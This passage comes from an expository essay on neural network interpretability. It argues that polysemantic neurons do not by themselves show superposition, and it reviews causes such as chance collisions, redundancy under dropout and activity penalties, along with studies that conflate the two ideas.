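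Once features can have several dimensions, the natural comparison is between m and the sum of their dimensions, and this can change whether a layer has excess count. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. Five directions in three dimensions are a case of excess count. But the layer could equally be said to hold two features: the hand in rock-paper-scissors, which needs two dimensions, and the result of a coin toss, which needs one. Their dimensions add up to three, so there is no excess.

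Ivanov and colleagues distinguish subspace sharing that only saves space, as between marine biology and abstract algebra, from sharing that reflects a relationship, as among the days of the week. To find groups that share a subspace, they use the matrix WWᵀ, which does not depend on the order of the features. In the example, it stretches the plane of the triangle by 1.5 and the coin's axis by 2. Three unrelated topics at 120° would also give 1.5, so the matrix can be used to find a group but not to determine why its members share a subspace.

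The evidence has to come from how inputs use the directions. If a text can activate January and March together, their sum points towards February with a length of 1.73. Separate features allow such a sum, but a single time of year doesn't. Prieto and colleagues draw a similar line between presence-coding features, which detect whether something is there, and value-coding features, which carry a number. The months in their word-list network are presence-coding: several can appear in one passage, and the circle reflects which months appear together. (The circle is also only a view of the two directions in which the months vary most, so it doesn't show that the months are confined to a plane.)

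Their example of value-coding is a network that learned to tell in which direction one American city lies from another. The 1,000 cities form a map. Two features, the coordinates, account for almost everything that the network does with the map, although one could also describe it as 1,000 features in a plane. Linear probes trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the coordinate directions, the network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22 per cent, about what guessing would give.

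Recent evidence suggests that language models represent weekdays as separate directions rather than as a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" moved a weekday's vector slightly towards the day before, which suggested a continuous circle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by about a minute at most, whereas a push of the same size out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle, mostly staying in line with one of the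 two days rather than settling between them.

This favours seven separate states over one continuous quantity. It doesn't settle whether they are seven features or one feature with seven possible values, so the number of features remains uncertain. Separate states are also easy to find for days of the week, since there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, to later work.

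## How neurons become polysemantic without superposition

A layer with more unrelated features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but a layer with more neurons than features can have them too. Researchers have proposed at least seven causes that don't require more features than dimensions. Some arise because training puts little pressure on the network to give each feature its own neuron, and others because mixing features helps the network. Some of these causes make feature directions overlap, and one makes them linearly dependent, so whether a layer counts as free of superposition can depend on the criterion.

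### Little reward for lining up

Feature directions can be perpendicular and still lie between the neuron axes, as the two-feature rotation showed. A ReLU on each neuron discourages this, but only weakly if the features are sparse.

Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, each have a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent. If their directions lie at 45° to the axes of a ReLU layer, the neurons have the values h₁ = ReLU(0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂) and h₂ = ReLU(0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂). A later layer can compute f₁ as 1.41h₁ and f₂ as 1.41(h₂ − h₁).

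| Active features | h₁ and h₂ | Reading of f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0 |
| Only 2 | 0 and 0.71 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | 0 and 1.41 | 0 and 2 |

The readings are wrong only when both features are active. If each is independently present with probability p, the total squared error averages 2p². Always guessing the two features' averages would give an error of 2p(1 − p), so the misaligned layer makes p/(1 − p) times as much error as guessing. When p is ½, the layer does no better than guessing. When p is 0.01, its error is only 1 per cent as large as that from guessing, and moving the features onto the axes could remove only that remaining error. Random variation in training, or a penalty on large weights, can easily outweigh this gain.

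The AlexNet with batch normalisation fits this account, since it was as accurate as the ordinary versions but had far fewer interpretable neurons. However, nobody has shown that its features were perpendicular.

### Chance at the start of training

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) argues that when a network's random initial weights make two features overlap on a neuron, training can strengthen that overlap. The paper calls the result incidental polysemanticity.

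The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* analyses a network that encodes d features in m neurons and reconstructs the feature vector f as ReLU(WᵀWf). Training penalises the sum of the neurons' absolute activations, which favours using few neurons for each feature. Two forces then act on a feature's weights. The first pulls the length of the feature direction towards 1 and strengthens each weight in proportion to its size. The second comes from the penalty and weakens every nonzero weight by the same amount, λ.

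For example, if the squared length is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and shrinks at a rate of 0.01, so it gets larger. A weight of 0.05 grows at a rate of 0.005 and shrinks at the same 0.01, so it falls to zero. As the length approaches 1, growth slows and larger and larger weights start to shrink, until only one is left. The neuron with the largest initial weight is the most likely to keep its weight.

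Two given features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/m. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

d(d − 1)/2m ≈ d²/2m

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives about 5 pairs, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. The arithmetic is the same as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

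If the two features in a collision have weights of the same sign on the shared neuron, each causes a false reading of the other, and training ends the collision by shrinking one or both weights. If the signs are opposite, the false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them, so training leaves the collision in place. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, which leaves about d²/4m polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in the example.

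The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest layer and 4 for the widest. The observed counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate.

These surviving pairs are antipodal, so their directions are linearly dependent. Elhage and colleagues' formal test would therefore detect superposition even in the layer with 16 times as many neurons as features. That layer lacks superposition only in the sense that it has no more features than dimensions.

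A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not increase the loss. If features sometimes occurred together, the reader expected far fewer polysemantic neurons, perhaps none. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together. By the earlier calculation for antipodal pairs, sharing adds 2p² to the loss when features are independent, which is tiny for rare features but substantial for common ones. So the effect is probably limited to sparse features.

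Another limitation is the penalty on activations, which developers seldom use. Without it, this network would have no privileged basis, because its hidden neurons have no nonlinearity. But Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so the effect does not depend on this penalty.

Widening the layer until m equals d can remove polysemanticity caused by a shortage of dimensions, but chance collisions persist until m is roughly d². With 10,000 features, for example, d²/4m falls to 1 only at 25 million neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a remedy that needs fewer neurons: duplicating the polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

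### Overlapping codes with neurons to spare

Mixed solutions may also be more likely by chance because there are more of them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden ReLU neurons to evaluate a logical formula. The formula had eight clauses, each true when two particular inputs were both on, and it was true if any clause was true.

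One neuron is enough for each clause. For inputs 3 and 11, for instance, ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1) is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The output had no bias, so the network would need a ninth neuron that is always on to push the answer towards "false" when no clause was true. That would still leave seven neurons unused.

In the trained network, each clause instead had a code made up of several neurons. The clause for inputs 3 and 11 used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The clause for inputs 9 and 13 used neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and the one for inputs 5 and 12 used neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Neuron 4 responded to four of the eight clauses.

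The network still works because two inputs from the same clause reinforce each other on every neuron in their code. Inputs 3 and 11 share six of these neurons, while inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different clauses, share only neurons 0 and 4. When inputs 3 and 4 are both on, those two neurons weakly signal "true", but neuron 3, which has a negative weight on the output, offsets that signal.

Written as lists of ones and zeros, the three codes have pairwise cosines of 0.41, 0.45 and 0.55, so no rotation can make them orthogonal. An invertible map can, because each code contains a neuron that the other two lack, which makes the three linearly independent. These codes would therefore meet the overlap condition of Prieto and colleagues' definition, even though the network has twice as many neurons as clauses.

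Adler and colleagues suggest that training usually ends in overlapping codes because these vastly outnumber codes that give each clause its own neuron. With eight clauses and 16 neurons, there are about 519 million ways to give each clause a different neuron, but about 10²⁶ ways to give each clause any four neurons. This count alone is weak evidence, because many of the 10²⁶ codes would overlap too much to work, and training may be more likely to reach some working codes than others. Adler and colleagues call for more evidence or a proof.

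Even though the neurons were mixed, Adler and colleagues could almost always reconstruct the whole formula from the network's weights, provided that the network was trained on enough data. Two inputs in the same clause have weights of similar size on every neuron, so the researchers matched each input to the one with the most similar weights, ignoring signs.

### Computations that need a mixture

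Sometimes a network mixes two variables because it needs the mixture. To multiply x by y, for example, a ReLU layer can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

If x = 3 and y = 1, this gives 16/4 − 4/4 = 3. The identity is useful because each square depends on only one number, and ReLUs can approximate the square of a single number. For whole numbers u, the following sum is exact:

u² = |u| + 2ReLU(|u| − 1) + 2ReLU(|u| − 2) + …

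The layer would therefore contain neurons such as ReLU(x + y − 2). A researcher who varies one input at a time will find that this neuron responds both when x is 3 and y is 0 and when x is 0 and y is 3. If x and y stand for unrelated things, the neuron looks polysemantic. But the problem has only two variables, however many neurons the layer has.

Networks sometimes have to compute products like this. Adler and colleagues cite work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The networks added numbers using a form of discrete Fourier transform, which represents them as angles. Adding angles this way requires multiplying their sines and cosines, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

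One can reply that the true features are x + y and x − y, so each neuron responds to only one feature and none is polysemantic. This fits Elhage and colleagues' preferred definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. If networks reliably multiply in this way, x + y is a feature. But under that definition, any mixture that networks reliably learn is a feature, and "polysemantic" would apply only to neurons that respond to mixtures learned by accident.

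The reply is less convincing for neurons whose triggers have no apparent connection, such as the ResNet50 neuron that responded to lipstick and wild boars. Adding those two features together has no obvious use in image classification. Useful computation may also fail to explain some neurons in language models, such as the one that fires on six unrelated word sequences. Chance collisions can join any two features, however unrelated, but the direct evidence for such collisions comes from small artificial networks.

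### Noise that rewards redundancy

A feature that depends on a single neuron is lost if that neuron fails. This matters in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. The network can protect two features by storing each of them twice, which takes four neurons. But three neurons are enough if their values are

f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂

If any one of these neurons fails, the other two still determine both features. For example, if the first neuron fails, subtracting the second neuron's activation from the third's gives f₁. The third neuron is polysemantic, although there are more neurons than features. The two feature directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), overlap but are linearly independent.

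*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) estimates how much a network can gain from redundancy. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, a code without redundancy keeps only about (1 − D)ᴺ of its information capacity. An error-correcting code can carry about 1 − D of the capacity through all N layers. With 10 per cent dropout and ten layers, the code without redundancy keeps about 35 per cent and the error-correcting code about 90 per cent.

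They also trained image networks with different amounts of dropout and examined the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along each main direction. With more dropout, the eigenvalues generally fell off faster, and in later layers they dropped in a step-like pattern. The activations therefore varied mostly along fewer directions, as one would expect from a redundant code.

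This experiment supports the link between noise and redundancy better than the link between redundancy and polysemanticity. A rotation leaves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix unchanged, so a layer that stores two copies of each feature on separate neurons would have the same eigenvalues as a rotated version in which every neuron mixes several features. The eigenvalues therefore cannot show whether dropout made the neurons polysemantic.

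### Variables that never reach their extremes together

Mixing variables within a neuron can also save energy. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose neurons cannot have negative values and which are penalized for activity and large weights. It examines when the code with the lowest total penalty gives each variable its own neurons.

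Two specialised neurons can carry two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, that range from −1 to 1 and average zero. Their values are s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where adding 1 keeps them from going below zero. If the penalty on activity is the mean squared value, the total for these two neurons is the variances of s₁ and s₂ plus 2. A mixed neuron with the value s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is a constant, has a penalty of the same two variances plus b². Mixing therefore has a lower penalty if b² is less than 2.

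The lowest value of s₁ + s₂ determines b. If both variables can be −1 on the same input, b must be 2 and b² is 4, so specialised neurons have a lower penalty than mixed ones. If the sum never falls below −1.2, because the variables never reach their lowest values together, b can be 1.2 and b² is 1.44. Mixing then has the lower penalty, no matter how many spare neurons there are.

Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for the best code to use specialised neurons in linear networks with more neurons than variables. The condition depends on the correlations between the variables and on which combinations of their extreme values occur. If every combination occurs, the best code uses specialised neurons, even if the variables are not independent. In one dataset, removing a single data point changed the best code from specialised to mixed.

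They also tested the idea in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, each image had a single lit pixel, and the network had to identify which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden neurons specialised in one or the other. Removing combinations at the corners of the range made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing those on the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while keeping the corners had a smaller effect than removing the corners. Without the energy penalties and the constraint against negative values, the neurons did not specialise even when the answers were independent.

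The account suits variables that always have some value, such as position, better than sparse features. Two sparse features are both absent from most inputs, so they are nearly always at their lowest values together. If they are also independent, the theory predicts that each will get its own neurons. The theory also assumes a penalty on activity. Dorrell and colleagues name ReLUs and weight decay as counterparts in ordinary machine learning, but these cover only the other two constraints.

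In this theory, a mixed code arises because it is the best one available, not because training got stuck. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) later showed that a large family of related problems is convex, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall. With chance collisions and overlapping codes, by contrast, training may miss an equally good or better solution with separate neurons.

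### Codes that are not sums of features

In all the causes so far, the network represents each variable along a direction, at least before the nonlinearity. A network could instead number its objects in binary. Three neurons that are either on or off can distinguish eight objects, numbered 0 to 7. Object 3 is then (0, 1, 1) and object 4 is (1, 0, 0). The last neuron is on for objects 1, 3, 5 and 7, so it looks polysemantic if these objects are unrelated.

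It makes more sense to describe the layer as having three features, one per digit, which need not mean anything to a human. The layer can't represent objects 3 and 4 together, because their codes add up to (1, 1, 1), the code for object 7. Object 0 leaves every neuron off, so it has no direction, but as long as only one object appears at a time, the other seven could be described as feature directions in three dimensions, and so as superposition. As with the months on a circle, the choice of description determines whether there are more features than dimensions.

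It is unclear how often real networks use such codes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of evidence against purely linear representations, including algorithms that rely on nonlinear transformations and features spread over several interacting subspaces. Nonlinear codes could therefore cause some polysemanticity, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

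### How much each cause contributes

Nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues said this had not been done for three competing explanations: rotated features, redundancy due to noise, and a shortage of dimensions. In November, Barez and colleagues still called superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and said that polysemantic neurons alone cannot establish it.

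*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) comes close to such a measurement. It introduces a measure of how much words with several meanings inflate the usual estimates of polysemanticity in individual MLP neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may seem to combine two concepts, when it may only be detecting the word. The measure can separate responses to a shared word from responses to different concepts, but it does not show whether the different concepts share a neuron because of chance, noise or a lack of space.

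The causes can act together, which is part of the difficulty. Two features may be assigned to the same neuron by chance and remain together because they are too sparse for the network to gain much by separating them. The collision formula doesn't solve the problem, because it requires the number of features, which is unknown in a trained model.

*Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether one can tell incidental from necessary polysemanticity without knowing what happened during training. The final weights may not be enough, because a neuron that carries two features with opposite signs could have the same weights in either case. The features may have collided by chance in a layer with thousands of unused neurons, or the network may have paired them because it had no room to keep them apart.

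## Claims about the amount of superposition that rest on the confusion

Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from superposition, yet researchers often judge the amount of superposition by looking at neurons. The reasoning runs:

1. Many of the network's neurons are polysemantic.
2. Polysemanticity comes from superposition.
3. So the more polysemantic the neurons are, the more superposition the network has.

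### Where the inference fails

Step 1 is a fair observation, though it relies on judgements about thresholds and which concepts count as related. Step 2 is too strong, because chance collisions, redundancy and rotated features also produce polysemantic neurons. Anyone who attributes all polysemantic neurons to superposition will overestimate it, and may report it in a layer with enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

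Step 3 would fail even if superposition caused every polysemantic neuron, because the share of polysemantic neurons can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of features can keep growing. The table compares four layers, each with 1,000 neurons and features that are all unrelated to one another.

| Features | Arrangement | Polysemantic neurons | Average features per neuron | Features beyond the number of dimensions |
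|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Perpendicular directions, turned by 45° in pairs | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Two on each neuron | 100% | 2 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Ten on each neuron | 100% | 10 | 9,000 |
| 5,000 | One on each of 999 neurons, the rest on the last | 0.1% | 5 | 4,000 |

The share of polysemantic neurons can overestimate or underestimate superposition. By this measure, the layer with 1,000 features seems to have as much superposition as the layer with 10,000, and the layer with 5,000 seems to have almost none. Counting the features on each neuron distinguishes 2,000 features from 10,000, but not 1,000 from 2,000, because each rotated feature counts towards two neurons.

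Careful writers can slip into this reasoning too. Barez and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to "representational constraints and superposition" in their chapter on basic concepts, then list these neurons first among the evidence for superposition in their chapter on hypotheses. Taken together, this is circular, because they cite the neurons as evidence for the superposition that they use to explain them. They then qualify this evidence, and add that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

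### Overlap that comes from a shared word

Some measures of polysemanticity compare the neurons that two inputs activate, and researchers may take a large overlap between unrelated texts as a sign of compression. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa asked how much of this overlap arises because the texts share a word such as "bank".

They took 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled each word's meaning. They compared pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. For each sentence, they recorded the MLP neurons' values at the word in question. They measured overlap mainly by cosine similarity, and also compared the sets of active neurons.

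In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

They summarise the comparison in a ratio:

R = (overlap from same word only − overlap from same meaning only) / (overlap from both − overlap from neither)

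For LLaMA-2-70B, R is 0.45, which means that the word accounts for nearly three quarters of the overlap, not 45%. If a shared word adds F to the overlap and a shared meaning adds M, then R = (F − M)/(F + M), so the word's share, F/(F + M), is (1 + R)/2. This assumes that the two effects add, which the data roughly support.

In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Much of the effect may come from the input, because R was already 0.71 to 0.89 in the models' word embeddings, before any processing. Ait Hou and Hwa reply that the first MLP layer exceeded this baseline in the models that predict the next word. But in GPT-2 it did so only slightly, and the second layer was already below the baseline. This fits a network that receives the same input for both meanings of "bank" and gradually separates them.

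When the researchers applied standard polysemanticity scores to their own sentences, about 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form. This figure applies only to words with several meanings, and the researchers state that it does not measure how much the scores overstate polysemanticity in general. More than 80 per cent of common English words have several meanings, but the researchers built their dataset to contain many sentences for each word.

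The effect on the labels was much smaller. They corrected the scores by identifying neurons that reliably detect a particular word. In GPT-2, this removed the polysemantic label from an average of 10.4 per cent of the neurons that had it in each layer. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 clearest detectors for each word.

So the study gives good reason to distrust overlap scores as measures of polysemanticity. It doesn't turn them into measures of superposition. Ait Hou and Hwa suggest that once researchers have separated out the effect of shared words, they can attribute the remaining overlap to compression, and their overview diagram calls this remainder "genuine superposition". A layer with four neurons and four features shows why this doesn't follow. Let the neurons have these values:

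- Neuron 1 is 2 if the word is "bank".
- Neuron 2 is 2 if the word is "lender".
- Neuron 3 is 1 if the topic is finance.
- Neuron 4 is 1 if the topic is rivers.

| What the two inputs share | Inputs | Activation vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and meaning | "bank" (finance) twice | (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Word only | "bank" (finance), "bank" (river) | (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 1) | 0.8 |
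| Meaning only | "bank" (finance), "lender" | (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Neither | "bank" (river), "lender" | (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0 |

Here R is 0.6, even though every neuron is monosemantic and the layer has exactly as many features as dimensions. The inputs overlap because they share features, and removing the word-detecting neurons would remove only one kind of shared feature. A fifth neuron that detects nouns would make all these inputs overlap, again without superposition. Even a carefully corrected overlap score compares inputs and doesn't count feature directions.

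The study also found that SAEs don't remove the effect. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the dictionary entries that were active for these words responded about equally to both meanings. Quadrupling a GPT-2 dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 entries barely changed this share, which suggests that a shortage of entries was not the cause. The researchers interpret such entries as detectors of word form. However, one of them responded equally to both meanings of 232 words and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can hardly be identifying a particular word.

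### "Monosemantic" as a name for less superposition

A mixture-of-experts model divides its layers into separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each input to only a few of them. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) asked whether this division reduces superposition. They distinguish polysemanticity from superposition correctly, but then, "for brevity", use "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition. They report "greater monosemanticity" in the abstract without this definition, so a reader could easily take the result to be about neurons.

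The experiments used small networks that compressed 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions. One network had a single block of 20 dimensions, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among four, ten or twenty experts. The researchers estimated the number of features per dimension by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions and dividing by the number of dimensions. They weighted each expert by how much the router used it. The length is about 1 for a feature that the network stores fully and 0 for one that it drops, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features.

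The undivided network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. In a smaller comparison with six dimensions in total, an undivided network stored 10 features (about 1.7 per dimension). Three experts together stored 8 (about 1.3 per dimension), which is still more features than dimensions.

This supports a claim about excess count, at least in small networks whose features the researchers know because they made them. It isn't evidence about neurons, because rotating the compressed layer changes neither the lengths nor the score. In these networks the rotation doesn't change the output either, because the compressed layer has no nonlinearity of its own.

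Squared lengths can also hide the fact that features share a dimension. If an expert with one dimension stores two features with weights of 0.71 and −0.71, the squares add up to 1, as they would for a single feature with a weight of 1. Chaudhari and colleagues also use a measure that detects this sharing. It divides a feature's squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all features onto its direction. Here, each feature gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or half a dimension.

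The undivided network reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The researchers are unsure whether the results carry over to large language models, where nobody knows the true features and the routing is more complex.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) makes the reverse inference, from neurons to superposition. Its probing experiments on language models found less polysemanticity in the neurons of experts than in those of ordinary MLPs. It then describes ordinary models as having a "high degree of superposition", although the experiments measured neurons. Routing alone could produce this difference, because each expert receives only some of the text. A neuron that would respond to both legal contracts and recipes will look monosemantic if its expert never receives recipes, even if its weights and the number of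 feature directions in the expert are unchanged.

### Four shapes in sixteen dimensions

A layer can also have a high superposition score when it has far more dimensions than features. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) studied networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Such a network gives each point an activation vector and repeatedly mixes in the vectors of neighbouring points. It then pools all the points' vectors into one vector for the whole graph.

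The graphs contained rings of three, four, five or six points. The networks had to decide whether a graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it contained both a square and a pentagon. Each layer had 16 dimensions, four times the number of shapes. For each shape, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether a point belonged to a ring of that shape, and treated the probe's direction as the feature direction.

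They used two main scores:

- The superposition index is the number of features divided by the effective number of axes that their directions use. To find the effective number, one takes the singular values of the table of directions, which show how strongly the directions extend along each main axis. Dividing these by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, and so on, and the effective number is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four perpendicular directions of equal length have an index of 1.
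- The overlap score compares the average squared cosine between directions with two reference values. It is 0 for the smallest possible overlap and 1 for the overlap expected of random directions.

The researchers trained each of three types of network 250 times. Many networks, including some that performed the task perfectly, had an index above 1 and an overlap score well above 0. With average pooling, 88, 64 and 44 per cent of runs for the three types had at least one pair of shapes with nearly parallel directions (a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9). The pair was most often triangles and squares, or pentagons and hexagons.

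Pertl and colleagues conclude that superposition "remains large" even though the layer is much wider than it needs to be. That is correct if superposition means overlap. But their background section defines it as having more features than dimensions, and this layer has only four features in 16 dimensions.

A simple arrangement reproduces both scores. Let triangles and squares have directions with a cosine of 0.9, let pentagons and hexagons do the same, and make the two pairs perpendicular to each other. The effective number of axes is then 3.24, so the index is 4/3.24, or 1.24. The overlap score is 1.08, slightly worse than random. Yet the four directions are linearly independent and leave 12 dimensions unused. (These are also reading directions, which may differ from the writing ones.)

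The detectors probably overlap because the shapes are similar, not because the layer is fitting unrelated features into too few dimensions. To detect a ring, the network has to pick up short walks that return to their starting point, and the detectors for rings of similar size reuse many of the same walks.

In a different task, some networks ended up using fewer dimensions than they had features, even though the layer had enough dimensions for every feature. The features in these networks therefore had to be linearly dependent. A ReLU can cause this by setting a dimension to zero on every input. Replacing the last ReLU with a version that lets small negative values through made such dead dimensions much rarer.

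Pertl and colleagues do not infer superposition from neurons. Rotation leaves both scores unchanged, and they measure alignment with the neuron axes separately, by dividing each direction's largest component by the direction's length. A reader who sees the word "superposition" could still mistakenly assume that four features were too many for the layer.

### Cleaner neurons after a new activation function

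A change that makes a network's neurons less polysemantic does not necessarily reduce superposition either, as an early experiment at Anthropic shows. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave language models a new activation function that they designed to reduce both polysemanticity and superposition. It multiplies each neuron's value by its share under softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers.

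For example, the function turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron keeps almost all of its length, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its length.

On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary models 30–50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm immediately after it restored the lost performance. The researchers then showed evaluators the texts that most strongly activated each neuron, without saying which model it came from. An evaluator spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one idea explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

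In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. That smaller rise amounts to about five neurons out of the 60 from each version, which could easily be chance.

The LayerNorm makes it doubtful that superposition fell as well. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm then rescales the whole vector, which cancels that division. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input as if each value x had become x·exp(x). But the evaluators saw the activations before the LayerNorm, where the division still made features spread across many neurons look small.

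Elhage and colleagues recognised this problem. They suspected that superposition could pass through the model in small activations, which the LayerNorm then enlarged. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which. They concluded that the new activation function may have made some features easier to interpret by hiding others.

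They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method, because a neuron's strongest activations had turned out to be a poor guide to its other activations, especially when researchers design networks to do well under that method.

The researchers also saw the loss and recovery of performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. The result does suggest that the models benefit from features spread over several neurons. But perpendicular features at an angle to the axes are also spread over several neurons, and softmax would shrink them in the same way. One can object that the researchers trained each model from the start with the new function, so a model with enough neurons could have learned features aligned with the axes without losing performance.

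That objection assumes training would find such an arrangement. In the April 2024 essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan describes small experiments in which it didn't. The networks had to compute simple functions, and a perfect solution with each feature on its own neuron was available. Training often produced a slightly worse solution. When Chan made the networks much wider, training produced perfect solutions, but with polysemantic neurons.

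### What the confusion costs

Chan wrote the essay after two conversations in which people assumed that superposition was just polysemanticity. The problems Chan describes are mostly practical, such as confused research proposals and time lost to misunderstandings. Chan estimates the lost time at hours as a grantmaker and dozens, if not hundreds, of hours as a researcher. These are one person's impressions, and Chan acknowledges that the loss from good projects that nobody funded or thought of is much harder to estimate.

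The most specific complaint, from Chan, is about methods that find a better basis. Chan sometimes hears, mostly from junior researchers but occasionally from very senior ones, that an existing idea from neuroscience or machine learning would solve superposition. In almost every case, the idea addresses polysemanticity with another cause.

Chan's main example is disentangled representation learning, which tries to train networks so that separate parts of a representation correspond to separate factors in the data, such as an object's position and colour. Chan, who had looked at the literature only briefly, says that the field almost always assumes far fewer important factors than dimensions.

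In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a method of this kind could give each of 100 perpendicular features its own axis, but it could not do this for 5,000 features. A researcher who tests it on a layer with 100 such features will see polysemanticity disappear and may claim that the method has solved superposition, even though the layer had no superposition.

Treating the terms as synonyms also makes it harder to notice errors in the theory of superposition. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition, any positive interference adds to the error. Chan suspects that real networks learn to filter out interference when it is small enough, which would change how many features they can store and how they arrange them. Someone who counts every polysemantic neuron as superposition has little reason to look for such a flaw, because the neurons will seem to confirm the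 theory either way.

### How much of this the literature already concedes

The papers that established the terms distinguish them. *Softmax Linear Units* reserves "polysemanticity" for the observation that neurons respond to several features and "superposition" for the hypothesis about why. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition can occur even in word embeddings, whose axes are arbitrary. Chan quotes a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, which states that superposition implies polysemanticity but not the reverse. Chan accepts that most written sources are clear about this and sees the confusion mainly in conversations and research proposals.

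A defender of the inference can also argue that superposition probably does cause much of the polysemanticity in real networks, as Chan believes, so polysemantic neurons are reasonable evidence that a network has some superposition. Elhage and colleagues use them this way when they say the best check on their small models is whether the predictions fit what researchers observe about polysemanticity. This evidence is weaker the more often polysemantic neurons would appear without superposition. In the small networks described earlier, they appeared in layers with many spare neurons, so a good fit only weakly favors superposition over the other explanations.

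## Measurements that can tell the two apart

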